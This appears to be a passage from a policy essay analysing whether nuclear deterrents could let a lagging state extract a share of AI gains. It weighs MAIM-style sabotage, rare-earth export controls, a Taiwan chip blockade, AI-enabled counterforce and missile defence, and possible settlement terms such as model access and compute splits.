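Russia is the most useful case because it took American money under the Nunn-Lugar program and remained a nuclear superpower. It could do both because it had inherited far more weapons than it needed. A lagging state with surplus weapons could also be paid to give up the excess, but the money would come with strict conditions. Nunn-Lugar paid for cutting up submarines and guarding warheads, which did little to make Russia richer. At $1 billion a year, the program cost about 0.01 percent of American output,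 far less than Nash's formula would give for even a 2 percent risk of war.

A state with no surplus weapons could seek wealth or technology in return for not building more. China, for example, could offer to stop expanding its arsenal, and satellites and inspectors could check part of that promise. This would put it in a position somewhat like that of Volpe's latent nuclear states. But China is building those missiles to make its deterrent harder to destroy. If AI improved the leading state's sensors, the lagging state would need the extra launchers more, just when it could get more for giving them up.

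The leading state would also have good reason to pay a rival for safety measures, such as guarding its warheads better or taking back launch authority from junior commanders. But a government that can earn money by ending a dangerous practice also has a reason to start one. Pifer suspects that a milder version of this happened in Ukraine, where some Ukrainians may have learned the warheads' value as a bargaining chip from Washington's early fixation on them.

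For a state that wants technology, though, the best precedent is probably the car factory at Tolyatti. The Soviet Union got modern machinery and thousands of trained technicians from it without giving up any missiles. But it had to pay for the machinery and training, and the seller's government didn't regard cars as a threat. A lagging state that wanted advanced chips would find far fewer sellers, and its missiles would give them another reason to hesitate.

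## Can the deterrent protect other forms of pressure?

A lagging state could also press its demand by threatening to damage the leading state's data centres, stop selling it essential minerals, or cut it off from the factories that make its chips. These threats are easier to believe than a threat to destroy cities because carrying them out need not be suicidal. The lagging state would keep its nuclear weapons in reserve to limit how hard the leading state could hit back. Strategists call a version of this the stability–instability paradox, in which two sides that don't dare start a nuclear war may both feel safer fighting at lower levels.

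Nash's formula can show what the weapons add. When both sides know what will happen if talks fail, the leading state's transfer to the lagging state is half the difference between their losses. Suppose the lagging state can stop exporting a mineral, which would cost the leading state 10 and the lagging state 4 in lost sales. The transfer is then 3, compared with 1.3 for a 2 percent risk of nuclear war.

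A leading state with no fear of nuclear weapons might respond with a naval blockade. If the blockade raised the lagging state's losses by 12 and left the leading state's unchanged, the transfer would be minus 3, so the lagging state would have to pay to end the dispute. A deterrent that ruled out the blockade would bring the transfer back to 3, making it worth 6 to the lagging state even if nobody mentioned it. But if the leading state would never have imposed a blockade over a mineral, the deterrent adds nothing.

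The deterrent doesn't prevent a reply in kind either. If the leading state stopped selling chips and the lagging state lost another 6 as a result, each would lose 10 in total and the transfer would be zero. The lagging state therefore needs pressure that hurts the leader more than itself even after the leader replies.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for this kind of pressure is in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI. A state that alone had superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at nearly all mental tasks, might invent weapons that overcome its rivals' deterrents. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect those rivals to sabotage any attempt to build it alone before it succeeds, and fear of sabotage to discourage states from trying.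 They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

A worried state would escalate its sabotage gradually, starting with espionage, then interfering covertly with the training of new models, and physically attacking data centres only if the milder steps failed. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, extends this sequence as far as nuclear attacks on AI infrastructure, but thinks each step is much less likely than the one before. Starting with the mildest steps would give the two governments time to negotiate before a war began.

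Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also think a state could use its ability to sabotage a project as leverage, mainly to demand transparency. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, mention checks on chip locations and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. They argue that governments won't hurry to accept such measures without a strong reason, and that the threat of sabotage would provide one.

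### Would the threat of sabotage work?

A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists this clear red line among the reasons nuclear deterrence works. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, similarly defines deterrence as requiring a clearly communicated line and a credible threat, and concludes that MAIM in its current form doesn't meet the conditions for stable deterrence. AI progress offers no obvious place to draw the line. Delaney points out that the leading state could add computing power and enlarge its training runs gradually, so that no single step seemed worth a war.

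Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at a large fleet of AIs designing the next generation of AI with full autonomy. They expect the step from there to superintelligence to take months or years, which would leave rivals time to act. They also argue that a vague threat can deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid.

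A vague threat is much less useful for collecting a payment than for deterring an action. A government that doesn't know exactly which actions would trigger a response can avoid anything close to them, but it can't pay an unspecified sum by an unspecified date. A lagging state that wanted a share would have to name its terms, and the leading state could then offer slightly less and see how the lagging state responded.

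The number of targets is a more practical problem. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the data centres for frontier AI are so large and give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground, and that protecting them would take a lot of time and effort and make the leader less competitive. Mazarr may also overestimate how many targets must be hit, since a saboteur could do a lot of harm without hitting them all. Delaney counts the threat as carried out if attacks delay American AI by six months. But a leader would concede much less to avoid a six-month delay than to save the whole project.

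Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that the victim could always tell who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this doesn't matter, because the risk of sabotage discourages a dangerous project whoever the saboteur is. I think they are right about stopping a project, but a state that wants payment can't stay anonymous, because the leader has to know whom to pay and would then also know whom to punish. A nuclear deterrent would help most here, since it might let the saboteur admit what it had done and survive any retaliation.

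The reply could still escalate. Delaney notes that AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power, so the victim may see an attack on it as more hostile than the attacker intended. Mazarr fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side watches the other's laboratories and is likely to misread what it sees. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the race for superintelligence creates these dangers anyway, and that an agreed escalation ladder would make each side's behaviour easier to predict. But Mazarr argues that Cold War peace depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first the normal way to enforce the rules.

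Physical attacks would therefore be very dangerous for the lagging state. If it values its survival at 1,000, as in the earlier example, and an attack brought a 2 percent risk of nuclear war, its expected loss would be 20.4, more than its entire wealth of 20. It would accept that risk only if it greatly feared the leader's AI, and the leader would know this. Espionage and minor cyberattacks carry far less risk but do less damage.

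### From stopping a project to sharing its product

One objection to MAIM is encouraging for a state that wants a share of AI gains. Hendrycks and Khoja report an argument by Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND that a government that stops its own AI project loses about as much as it would if a rival wrecked it. The threat of sabotage therefore gives the government little reason to stop.

Paying a share is cheaper than stopping. If the AI gains are worth 50, a leader that obeyed an order to stop would lose all 50, the same as it would lose to successful sabotage. If the saboteur asked for 10 instead, the leader would do better to pay whenever it thought a refusal carried more than a one-in-five chance of losing the project. (If sabotage would only cause a delay worth 10, a one-in-five chance would justify paying no more than 2.)

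The saboteur's motive makes it hard to use the threat of sabotage to demand money. In Delaney's account, China attacks American AI projects because it expects to lose its independence or its place as a great power if they succeed. Money wouldn't remove that fear. If a lagging state offered to leave a project alone for money, the leading state could reasonably conclude that its rival had never been frightened enough to risk a war.

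The threat of sabotage is most believable when AI might give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all its rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) observe in *Against racing to AGI* that coming second is much less frightening without such an advantage, because the winner couldn't dominate the other nations, which might catch up. A leader that was only getting richer would have less reason to expect sabotage, even though it would have plenty of money to share.

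A frightened state would more plausibly ask for inspections, a slower pace, or access to the models. Access comes closest to a share of AI gains, and it would also make the lagging state safer by narrowing the gap. But Delaney thinks a mutual slowdown is the more likely bargain, with China limiting its own AI in return. That would help the lagging state keep up but postpone the gains for everyone.

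Delaney also roughly estimates a 70 percent chance that China will come to expect disempowerment, a 60 percent chance that it then delays American AI by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States then backs down. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. But the United States could back down by slowing its project instead of offering China a share. If those two responses were equally likely, the chance of an offer would be about one in eight.

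Over time, the leader could also protect its AI infrastructure instead of paying. Mazarr recommends hiding, dispersing and defending it, as well as mutual promises not to attack it. The defences would be expensive, but they would last, whereas a saboteur could demand more money every year. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that rivals would see heavy protection as a sign of hostile intent, so the construction period could be dangerous. A lagging state would be most likely to get paid before the work began.

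### Minerals for chips

Delaney mentions in passing that a state could also put pressure on a rival with export controls, as China and the United States have done to each other. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022 and has expanded the rules intermittently, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. China's strongest reply has been to restrict exports of rare earths, a group of 17 metals. China refines more than 90 percent of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

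In April 2025, amid a dispute over tariffs, China began requiring a licence for every export of seven rare earths. They include dysprosium and terbium, which manufacturers need for the powerful magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. China also banned exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to 16 American entities (Xinhua, *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities*, 2026).

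The pressure seems to have won China a concession. In July 2025 the United States agreed to let Nvidia resume selling China the H20, a weaker version of its AI chips. Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, linked the decision to the talks over rare earths.

The dispute got worse that autumn. At the end of September the United States extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates. In October China announced controls on five more rare earths, on some processing technology, and on foreign products made with Chinese rare earths. The controls on foreign products copied a method the United States had long used for chips. Presidents Trump and Xi then met in South Korea, and in November both governments suspended their newest measures for a year.

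When the year ended in November 2026, both governments kept their rules suspended instead of enforcing or withdrawing them. China extended its pause by only two months while the two governments negotiated a longer trade deal, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The American pause now ends on the same day, according to a notice from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

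Less than a week after those extensions, the United States announced a new rule on advanced chips. Chinese companies had been renting such chips in other countries' data centres, and BIS (2026) said the rule would stop them from using these rentals to get around existing controls. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides companies headquartered in China with computing power above a set threshold. That threshold is equal to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which is tiny by the standards of frontier AI. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. It also makes it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made abroad.

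China promised "necessary measures" in response to new US chip curbs, according to CNA's *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'* (2026). A week later, it instead extended a pause on its 2024 restrictions on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026) describes this as an effort to avoid escalation after Trump and Xi's third meeting of the year. They plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

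| Measure | Introduced | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese licences for seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force |
| Chinese controls on five more rare earths and on foreign products containing Chinese ones | October 2025 | On hold until 10 January 2027 |
| Chinese restrictions on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | 2024 | On hold until 27 January 2027 |
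| American restrictions on affiliates of blacklisted companies | September 2025 | On hold until 10 January 2027 |
| American licences for chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies | November 2026 | In force; existing data centres have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence |

China's controls on minerals helped it get weaker chips and hold off the affiliates rule, but they didn't remove the main chip controls or prevent the new rule on data centres. Each government has mostly used its leverage to cancel the other's. This looks a lot like the case in which both sides can hurt each other about equally and the transfer is close to zero.

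### Did nuclear weapons matter to the exchange?

Neither government tied these measures to nuclear weapons in its public announcements, but a government could take a rival's arsenal into account without saying so. A better test is what the United States would have done if China had the same mines and refineries but no nuclear weapons.

The United States would probably have done much the same if China had no nuclear weapons. A war with China would still be ruinous, and would itself cut off the minerals. Arab oil producers had no nuclear weapons when they imposed an embargo on the United States in 1973, and the United States didn't invade them. The deterrent may make China more confident that a trade dispute won't lead to war, but no step in the minerals dispute seems to have depended on it.

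China got a concession on AI chips by controlling something that American manufacturers needed to buy. Russia has about seven times as many usable warheads as China but got no such concession, which suggests that warheads were not the source of China's leverage.

China's mineral leverage can weaken with use, because each export restriction gives buyers more reason to pay for mines and refineries elsewhere. Building these could take many years, so China can probably use the threat several more times. But a permanent share of AI gains would require leverage that lasts as long as the payments.

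### Taiwan's chip factories

The leading state's AI depends on chips as well as minerals, and most of the world's most advanced chips come from Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Hendrycks and Khoja think the supply chains for the best AI hardware are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years.

Seizing the factories would probably gain China little. The factories need machines, software and chemicals from the United States, Europe and Japan, and thousands of engineers who know how to run them. An invasion could damage the buildings, drive away the engineers and end the foreign deliveries. Even if China captured every factory intact, it might not be able to keep making advanced chips.

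China could more easily deny the chips to everyone. Suppose the United States has 74 units of computing power and China has 14, in line with their current shares of the world total. In a normal year, the United States might double its stock while China expanded its own by half from its own factories, giving 148 to 21, or about seven to one. If a blockade stopped all American growth, the ratio would be 74 to 21, or about 3.5 to one. The United States would still be well ahead, because the chips already in its data centres would keep working. But it would have only half the computing power it had expected, and might concede a lot to avoid that.

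Stopping chip production in Taiwan would hurt China too, but American export controls are reducing that loss by limiting what China can buy there. The News International reports that Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers halted some shipments to Chinese buyers after the November rule. Controls intended to preserve America's lead could make a Chinese threat to Taiwan's factories more believable.

A blockade would also bring the two militaries into contact, which a dispute over AI gains would not normally do. China could begin by inspecting a few ships and then stop more. The United States would have to choose between accepting this and sending its navy, risking a larger war. If China had no nuclear weapons, the United States could attack the ports and airfields supporting the blockade with much less fear for its own cities.

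Delaney suggests that once fighting had broken out over Taiwan, attacks on AI infrastructure in the United States would seem less outlandish. The leader would then have to worry about its existing chips as well as new ones.

Pressure on Taiwan has a serious drawback as a way to get a share of AI gains, though. China wants the island for reasons unrelated to chips, so it would be unlikely to give up its claim in return for access to AI. The leading state might grant that access and still face another blockade a few years later. The Soviet Union had a similar local advantage over West Berlin, but the Western powers still refused to leave.

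The leverage would also shrink as companies built more advanced factories outside Taiwan. If China destroyed the ones in Taiwan, it would lose the leverage at once, because it would have nothing to offer the leader in return for payment.

### How much of the leverage is nuclear?

Nuclear weapons contribute most to the forms of pressure that are most likely to cause a war, which would also be the hardest for a lagging state to threaten credibly.

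| Form of pressure | Credibility | Cost to the lagging state | Staying power | What nuclear weapons add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage and cyberattacks on AI projects | High | Low | Lasts until the leader improves its security | Some protection if the attacker admits responsibility |
| Physical attacks on data centres | Low, unless the attacker fears for its survival | Very high | Lasts until the leader disperses or protects them | A lot |
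| Withholding minerals | High, since China has done it | Moderate: lost sales and lost access to chips | Years, until other suppliers replace China | Almost nothing |
| Blockading Taiwan | Moderate | Very high | Years, until factories elsewhere replace Taiwan's | A lot |

Only the mineral controls have won anything related to AI, namely permission to buy weaker chips. Their leverage is almost entirely economic. The nuclear deterrent would supply much more of the leverage, perhaps over half, in a blockade of Taiwan or an attack on data centres, because the leading AI power could respond to either with overwhelming force if it felt safe from nuclear retaliation.

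A deterrent can therefore protect a lagging state that already has another way to hurt the leader, but it can't give a state one. China has minerals, a large market and a coast close to Taiwan. North Korea has none of these, and its missiles would mostly protect its ability to carry out cyberattacks.

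## Would AI end the leverage by weakening the deterrent?

A lagging state's missiles give it leverage only while the leading state expects some of them to get through. Winter-Levy and Lalwani described to 80,000 Hours three ways the leading state might escape retaliation. It could find and destroy the lagging state's nuclear forces before they launch (a "splendid first strike"), disable the networks that carry launch orders, or shoot down any missiles that are fired. A real attempt would probably combine all three, since missile defences are more effective when few missiles are left.

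### Finding every weapon

AI would help an attacker most by sorting data. Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can digest. Software trained on pictures of mobile launchers could greatly shrink the area an attacker has to search and bomb. To track submarines, software could combine data from sonar, magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls, and radar satellites that look for faint surface wakes.

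The ocean limits what such a system could do. Underwater drones have short endurance and can't communicate far without giving themselves away. A navy can also create false targets by playing recordings of its submarines through underwater speakers. Winter-Levy cites a study in which Tom Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. But at times between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean.

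Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues that better computers won't make every weapon visible. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin 2025), a review of Geist's book, explains why. Sensor readings may be faulty or planted by the enemy, and deciding which ones to ignore requires a theory that can't come from the readings. Adding sensors also increases the computing needed to combine all the readings into one picture, and that need grows faster than anyone can add computers. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Geist expects AI to be at least as useful for deception, as a "fog of war machine", as for finding weapons.

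Lin adds that the computing limit applies to the worst case. Ordinary cases may be much easier, and an approximate answer often takes far less computing. So Geist gives good reason to think that nobody could guarantee a successful strike in advance, but does not show that a strike would fail.

The lack of a guarantee still matters a lot, because the attacker can lose its cities even if its strike is nearly perfect. Suppose a state has 10 submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers on the road, and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each. If those chances are independent, the attacker destroys all 110 about a third of the time. To be 99 percent sure of destroying them all, it would need a 99.99 percent chance against each one. Many could also survive because of a single shared mistake, such as a decoy that fools every sensor. Fearon argues in Kreps and colleagues that no AI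 could reliably estimate the odds of such an operation, because thousands of uncertain steps have to go right and nobody can rehearse them together.

### Blocking the order to fire

Cyberattacks on command and control are harder to judge because governments keep these networks secret. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that the American system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers. Some countries' command bunkers are 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. An attacker also can't test its malware on the real network, because that might look like the start of a war.

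Nuclear weapons are fairly primitive. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, note that the first ones contained no computing equipment and that missiles can run on 1950s technology. Fearon thinks a cyberattack on communications would have only a temporary effect, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. An hour's delay could help the attacker a great deal, but only if it already knew where the weapons were.

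### Shooting down what is left

In the example of 110 targets, the attacker misses only about one on average. A missile defence that could stop a few missiles would therefore improve the attacker's odds far more than it would against a full attack.

Today's defences are weak even by that standard. The United States has 44 interceptors designed to stop intercontinental missiles, each with about a 55 percent chance of a hit, according to Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*. If misses were independent and there were no decoys, firing four at each warhead would stop it about 96 percent of the time, and the whole stock would cover 11 warheads. A single Russian or Chinese missile could carry five to 10, according to Lamb and Grego's *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (2026). They write that the United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile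 defence over seven decades, and that no system has been shown capable of stopping even one warhead under the conditions of a real nuclear attack.

President Trump's Golden Dome is supposed to do much better, partly by using interceptors in orbit to hit missiles just after launch. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in May 2026 that a system of this kind would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years, compared to the $185 billion budgeted (DefenseScoop, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Golden Dome Shield to Cost $1.2 Trillion, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that such a system would probably still fail against an all-out attack. Golden Dome's leaders now say they will start by defending against smaller threats, such as a strike by a country like North Korea.

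Orbital interceptors are expensive because, at any given moment, most of them are too far from a launch to stop it. They have three to five minutes to reach a rising missile, so they must fly low, where the thin air drags them down within about five years. CBO's design has 7,800 satellites at $22 million each and replaces nearly 1,600 of them every year, according to *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*. *There’s Not Enough Money in the World for Trump’s Golden Dome* (Wilkins, 2026) cites an American Physical Society estimate that 1,600 or more interceptors are needed for each modern solid-fuel missile.

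Even a perfect missile defense would leave other ways to deliver a nuclear bomb. Fearon mentions smuggling small devices into the leading state's cities in advance or releasing underwater drones near its ports. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to travel very long distances.

### The case that cheap production changes the answer

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a disarming strike is out of reach today because it is too expensive, although all the necessary technologies exist in some form. If AI took over most of the design, testing and paperwork in aerospace, military hardware might cost a tenth as much by the mid-2030s. The leading state could then build radar satellites to find launchers and submarines, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, all at the same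 time.

The argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, meaning how much one side must spend to counter a weapon the other side adds. In Pimpale's illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, so the defender runs out of money first. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the lagging state's missiles stayed at $1 million, the advantage would shift to the defender.

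Pimpale's longer study sets the scenario between 2032 and 2038. It assumes that AI keeps improving at about its recent pace and can do most office work and programming, without necessarily being superintelligent. Only the United States or China could make the attempt, with Russia appearing only as a target. The leading state would need two to five years to build the system once its AI lead was large enough. An attack would be easiest in peacetime and without warning, when mobile launchers are in their garrisons and only a few submarines are at sea. Missiles fired from submarines close to the coast could arrive in under 10 minutes, while leaders need at least 15 to assess a warning and order a reply. Precise, low-yield warheads might keep deaths in the tens of thousands instead of the millions, which Pimpale thinks would make it easier for a government to decide to attack.

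The estimate of a tenfold saving has the weakest support. Pimpale bases it on the accounts of two rocket companies, where research and administration make up about 50 to 70 percent of spending. If AI made all of that free, costs would still be about a third to a half of what they are now. To reach a tenth, the companies would also have to cut building and launch costs by two thirds to four fifths. Some of that saving is possible. For example, a star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can sell for over $100,000 although its parts may cost a few thousand. Pimpale's assumption about AI itself may be too cautious. Pimpale expected systems to handle multi-day software tasks in the early 2030s, but in late 2026 they often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

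At CBO's price, 100,000 interceptors would cost $2.2 trillion, plus $440 billion a year for replacements. The full saving would cut that to a tenth, or $220 billion plus $44 billion a year, which a superpower could afford.

But they would stop only about 60 modern missiles launched together from one area, if each missile takes 1,600 interceptors to stop. Every extra missile would require another $3.5 billion of interceptors, even at the reduced price. If a missile and its launcher cost the lagging state $100 million (a guess), adding a missile is far cheaper than adding the interceptors to stop it. But if only one missile in 50 survives the first strike, the lagging state has to spend $5 billion for each missile that the defence must stop, which is more than the leading state spends on interceptors. Cheap interceptors therefore threaten the deterrent mainly in combination with very good sensors,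 which is where Geist's and Fearon's doubts matter most.

### How fast could the lagging state respond?

Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether AI advances become usable weapons faster than threatened states can adapt. Some adaptations are quick, but others take longer than Pimpale's two-to-five-year timeframe.

| Response | Likely time | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Sending submarines to sea and launchers onto the roads | Days or weeks | Expensive to keep up, with more accidents |
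| Netting, tunnels and decoys | Months to a few years | Better sensors may learn to see through them |
| More missiles and warheads | Years | The leading state may build faster and more cheaply |
| Torpedoes and other ways around missile defence | Years, unless already in development | Discovery could itself cause a crisis |
| New submarines | A decade or more | Sensors may improve before the submarines are ready |

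These times are approximate, except for the last. The United States began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and plans to finish it in 2031, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025). In *AI and International Security* (2026), Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI imagine AI speeding up research on undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. By 2040, before the last of the 12 planned submarines first deployed, the science would be 50 years ahead of where it was expected to be when that submarine retired.

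The lagging state has the advantage of knowing its own forces. Lin notes that it can test decoys and other countermeasures against simulated attacks, while the attacker has to guess what they are. Pimpale replies that a state with better AI can defeat each countermeasure faster than its rival can devise new ones. That is plausible for satellites and software but less obvious for tunnels, which the rival can dig with ordinary machinery.

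The size of the AI lead also matters. If China trails by seven months and the leading state needs at least two years to build its system, China would have equally good design software long before the system was ready, though fewer chips to run it on. Russia would be in much more trouble if, as Pimpale expects, it relies on open models several years behind the frontier. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* gives a similar ranking, in which China could probably keep its deterrent, Russia's would give it time that it might be unable to use, and the smaller nuclear powers would be the easiest to disarm. The state with the most reason to demand a share of AI gains could therefore be the least able to maintain its nuclear threat.

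*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that automatic launch could appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Goldstein and Salib describe a version that fires unless someone sends a coded cancellation at regular intervals. They also describe a stockpile that a state could explode on its own territory, threatening the world's climate without getting past any missile defence. Such devices might deter an invasion but, like the Dead Hand, they would be a poor way to claim a share of AI gains.

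### What doubt does to the price

The leading state can benefit from being able to launch a disarming strike without launching one, as long as that ability changes what both governments expect from a war. In Nash's formula, the lagging state receives *q* (the chance that a refusal leads to war) times half the difference between the two sides' losses. The earlier figure of 65*q* is based on the leading state being certain to lose everything. The table below shows the results when that loss is less likely but the lagging state would still lose everything.

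| Believed chance that the lagging state's retaliation succeeds | Transfer, counting wealth only | Transfer, with survival worth 1,000 to each side |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 65*q* | 65*q* |
| 95% | 61*q* | 36*q* |
| 90% | 58*q* | 8*q* |
| 80% | 50*q* | −50*q* |
| 50% | 28*q* | −223*q* |

If both sides value survival highly, the lagging state loses its claim to a share once its chance of retaliating successfully falls below about 89 percent. Below that threshold, it has more to fear from a war than the leading state does, and under the formula it would pay the leading state for peace. But an arsenal with an 80 percent chance of working is still an excellent defence, since few governments would invade a country when the risk of retaliation is that high. AI could therefore end the lagging state's ability to demand a share of the gains while leaving it safe from conquest.

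The leading state would need much greater confidence to attack. Tan gives a formula for the prize that would justify a first strike, based on the chance of success and the damage if it fails. If the leading state would only avoid a payment of 10 by succeeding, and would lose its wealth and its survival by failing, it must be more than 99 percent sure of success. If missile defences limited the damage to a tenth of that, 92 percent would be enough. Even then, leaders may hold back. Winter-Levy points out that the United States had nuclear weapons for several years before the Soviet Union did and didn't use them to disarm it.

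The two states can also disagree about whether the deterrent still works. Both can watch a missile shield go up, because new satellites and interceptors are visible. But the leading state might learn to find every launcher by using better software to read old satellite images, and its rival might not notice. The rival would then keep demanding as large a share of the AI gains as before. The leading state could prove that the deterrent had weakened only by revealing what it knew, which would help the rival fix the weakness. A lagging state could also wrongly believe that its deterrent was failing, and so accept poor terms or put its forces on a more dangerous footing.

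Pressing a demand would also make the lagging state harder to disarm for a while. The strike Pimpale describes works best against forces at rest, but a government in a nuclear crisis would send its submarines to sea and its mobile launchers onto the roads. The leading state's best chance to disarm its rival would therefore come before any demand was made.

### Whether the leading state can wait

A leading state that expects its rival's weapons to become useless may prefer to stall. How much it will concede now depends on whether the deterrent lasts, erodes slowly or has a known end date. The next table keeps the earlier assumptions of a 1 percent yearly risk of war during the standoff and a 4 percent discount rate, and also assumes that the lagging state stops pressing once the threat would gain it nothing more.

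| Expected future of the deterrent | Transfer, counting wealth only | Transfer, with survival worth 1,000 to each side |
|---|---|---|
| Works indefinitely | 13 | 13 |
| Chance of working falls by a twentieth each year | 5.6 | 0.7 |
| Works fully for 10 years, then fails | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Works fully for five years, then fails | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Works fully for two years, then fails | 1.2 | 1.2 |

A deterrent is worth the most when it lasts, because the leading state can't escape the danger by delaying. If Fearon, Geist and Winter-Levy are right, a state that keeps investing in its forces will normally have a lasting deterrent. When survival counts for a lot, even slow erosion ends the deterrent's bargaining value in less than three years, though the deterrent still works most of the time for many years.

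A known end date for the leverage would be the most dangerous case, because the lagging state would have a reason to press hard before that date and the leading state would have a reason to stop paying after it. A missile shield with a published construction schedule could create such a date, but the date would be uncertain because shields tend to run late and the lagging state would be working on ways around them.

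Waiting is attractive only if the standoff is fairly safe. A leading state that values its survival at 1,000 would accept a total risk of about 0.87 percent to avoid paying 10. If the yearly risk were 0.1 percent, it could wait eight years, which is longer than the two to five years Pimpale gives for construction. If the yearly risk were 1 percent, it couldn't wait even one year. A lagging state that wanted payment before the shield was ready would have to make the standoff more dangerous, but it also values its survival highly and so has strong reason not to.

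The lagging state would usually do better to keep its deterrent working longer. In the table, moving the deterrent's expected failure from five years away to ten raises the transfer by 2.2, more than a tenth of the lagging state's wealth. Decoys and tunnels might cost much less than that, and they would also protect the country if the leading state never paid.

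## What could a settlement consist of?

If the lagging state has kept its deterrent working and the leading state is willing to talk, the two governments would have to agree on what changes hands.

| Term | What the lagging state gets | What the leading state gives up | Can the leading state take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid access to models | Use of the best AI, in amounts the leader allows | Very little, and it earns revenue | Yes, at once |
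| Chip sales | Its own capacity to train and run AI | Part of its lead in compute | It can stop new deliveries but not recover old ones |
| A fixed split of compute | A guaranteed share of AI labour | Possibly a large part of its compute | Yes, if the chips are on its territory |
| Transfer of algorithms | Better methods for building models | Its lead in research | No, but it can withhold new ones |
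| Joint development | New models as soon as they exist | Its lead and its secrecy | Only by ending the project, and each side keeps what it has learned |
| Payments or equity | Money | Part of its income | It can stop payments or freeze shares |

### Access, chips and compute

The leading state gives up least by renting out its models. Firms in the lagging state would send their work to data centres abroad and get back the results, but would learn little about building such models themselves.

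A contract for access would need to specify an amount of computing power as well as a model. Goldstein and Salib point out in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025) that having the world's best model does a country little good if it has 10,000 times less compute than its rival, because it can run only one copy for every 10,000 the rival runs. A leader that promised access to its best model but rationed it heavily could keep nearly all the benefit.

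A state that buys chips can keep using them after falling out with the seller, but chips go out of date within a few years, so the buyer still depends on new deliveries. China seems to take that dependence seriously. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the most advanced AI chip China could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that China had ordered few of them while it tried to build up its own chip industry. A lagging state may turn down good chips if buying them would keep it dependent for longer.

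A fixed split would guarantee the lagging state a fraction of all compute, so its share wouldn't shrink as the leader built more. An equal split would require a large concession from the leader. If the United States has 74 units of compute and China has 14, equality means 44 each, so the United States would hand over two fifths of its stock and China's would triple. They could instead reach equality by dividing only new chips, but if their combined stock doubled to 176 units, China would have to receive 74 of the 88 new units. A promise to keep China at its present 16 percent of the combined total would require the United States to give up far less and would still stop the relative gap from widening.

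### Know-how and money

A training method costs almost nothing to copy, and the leader can keep using it after sharing it, though it will no longer be the only one who has it. A steady flow of methods gives the leader more influence than one large transfer would, since it can withhold the next one. Stafford and Trager (2022) suggest in *The IAEA Solution* that the leader could either hand over everything it discovered before a certain date or disclose particular milestones on a schedule. Methods are worth more to a state with plenty of chips, so China would gain more from them than Russia would.

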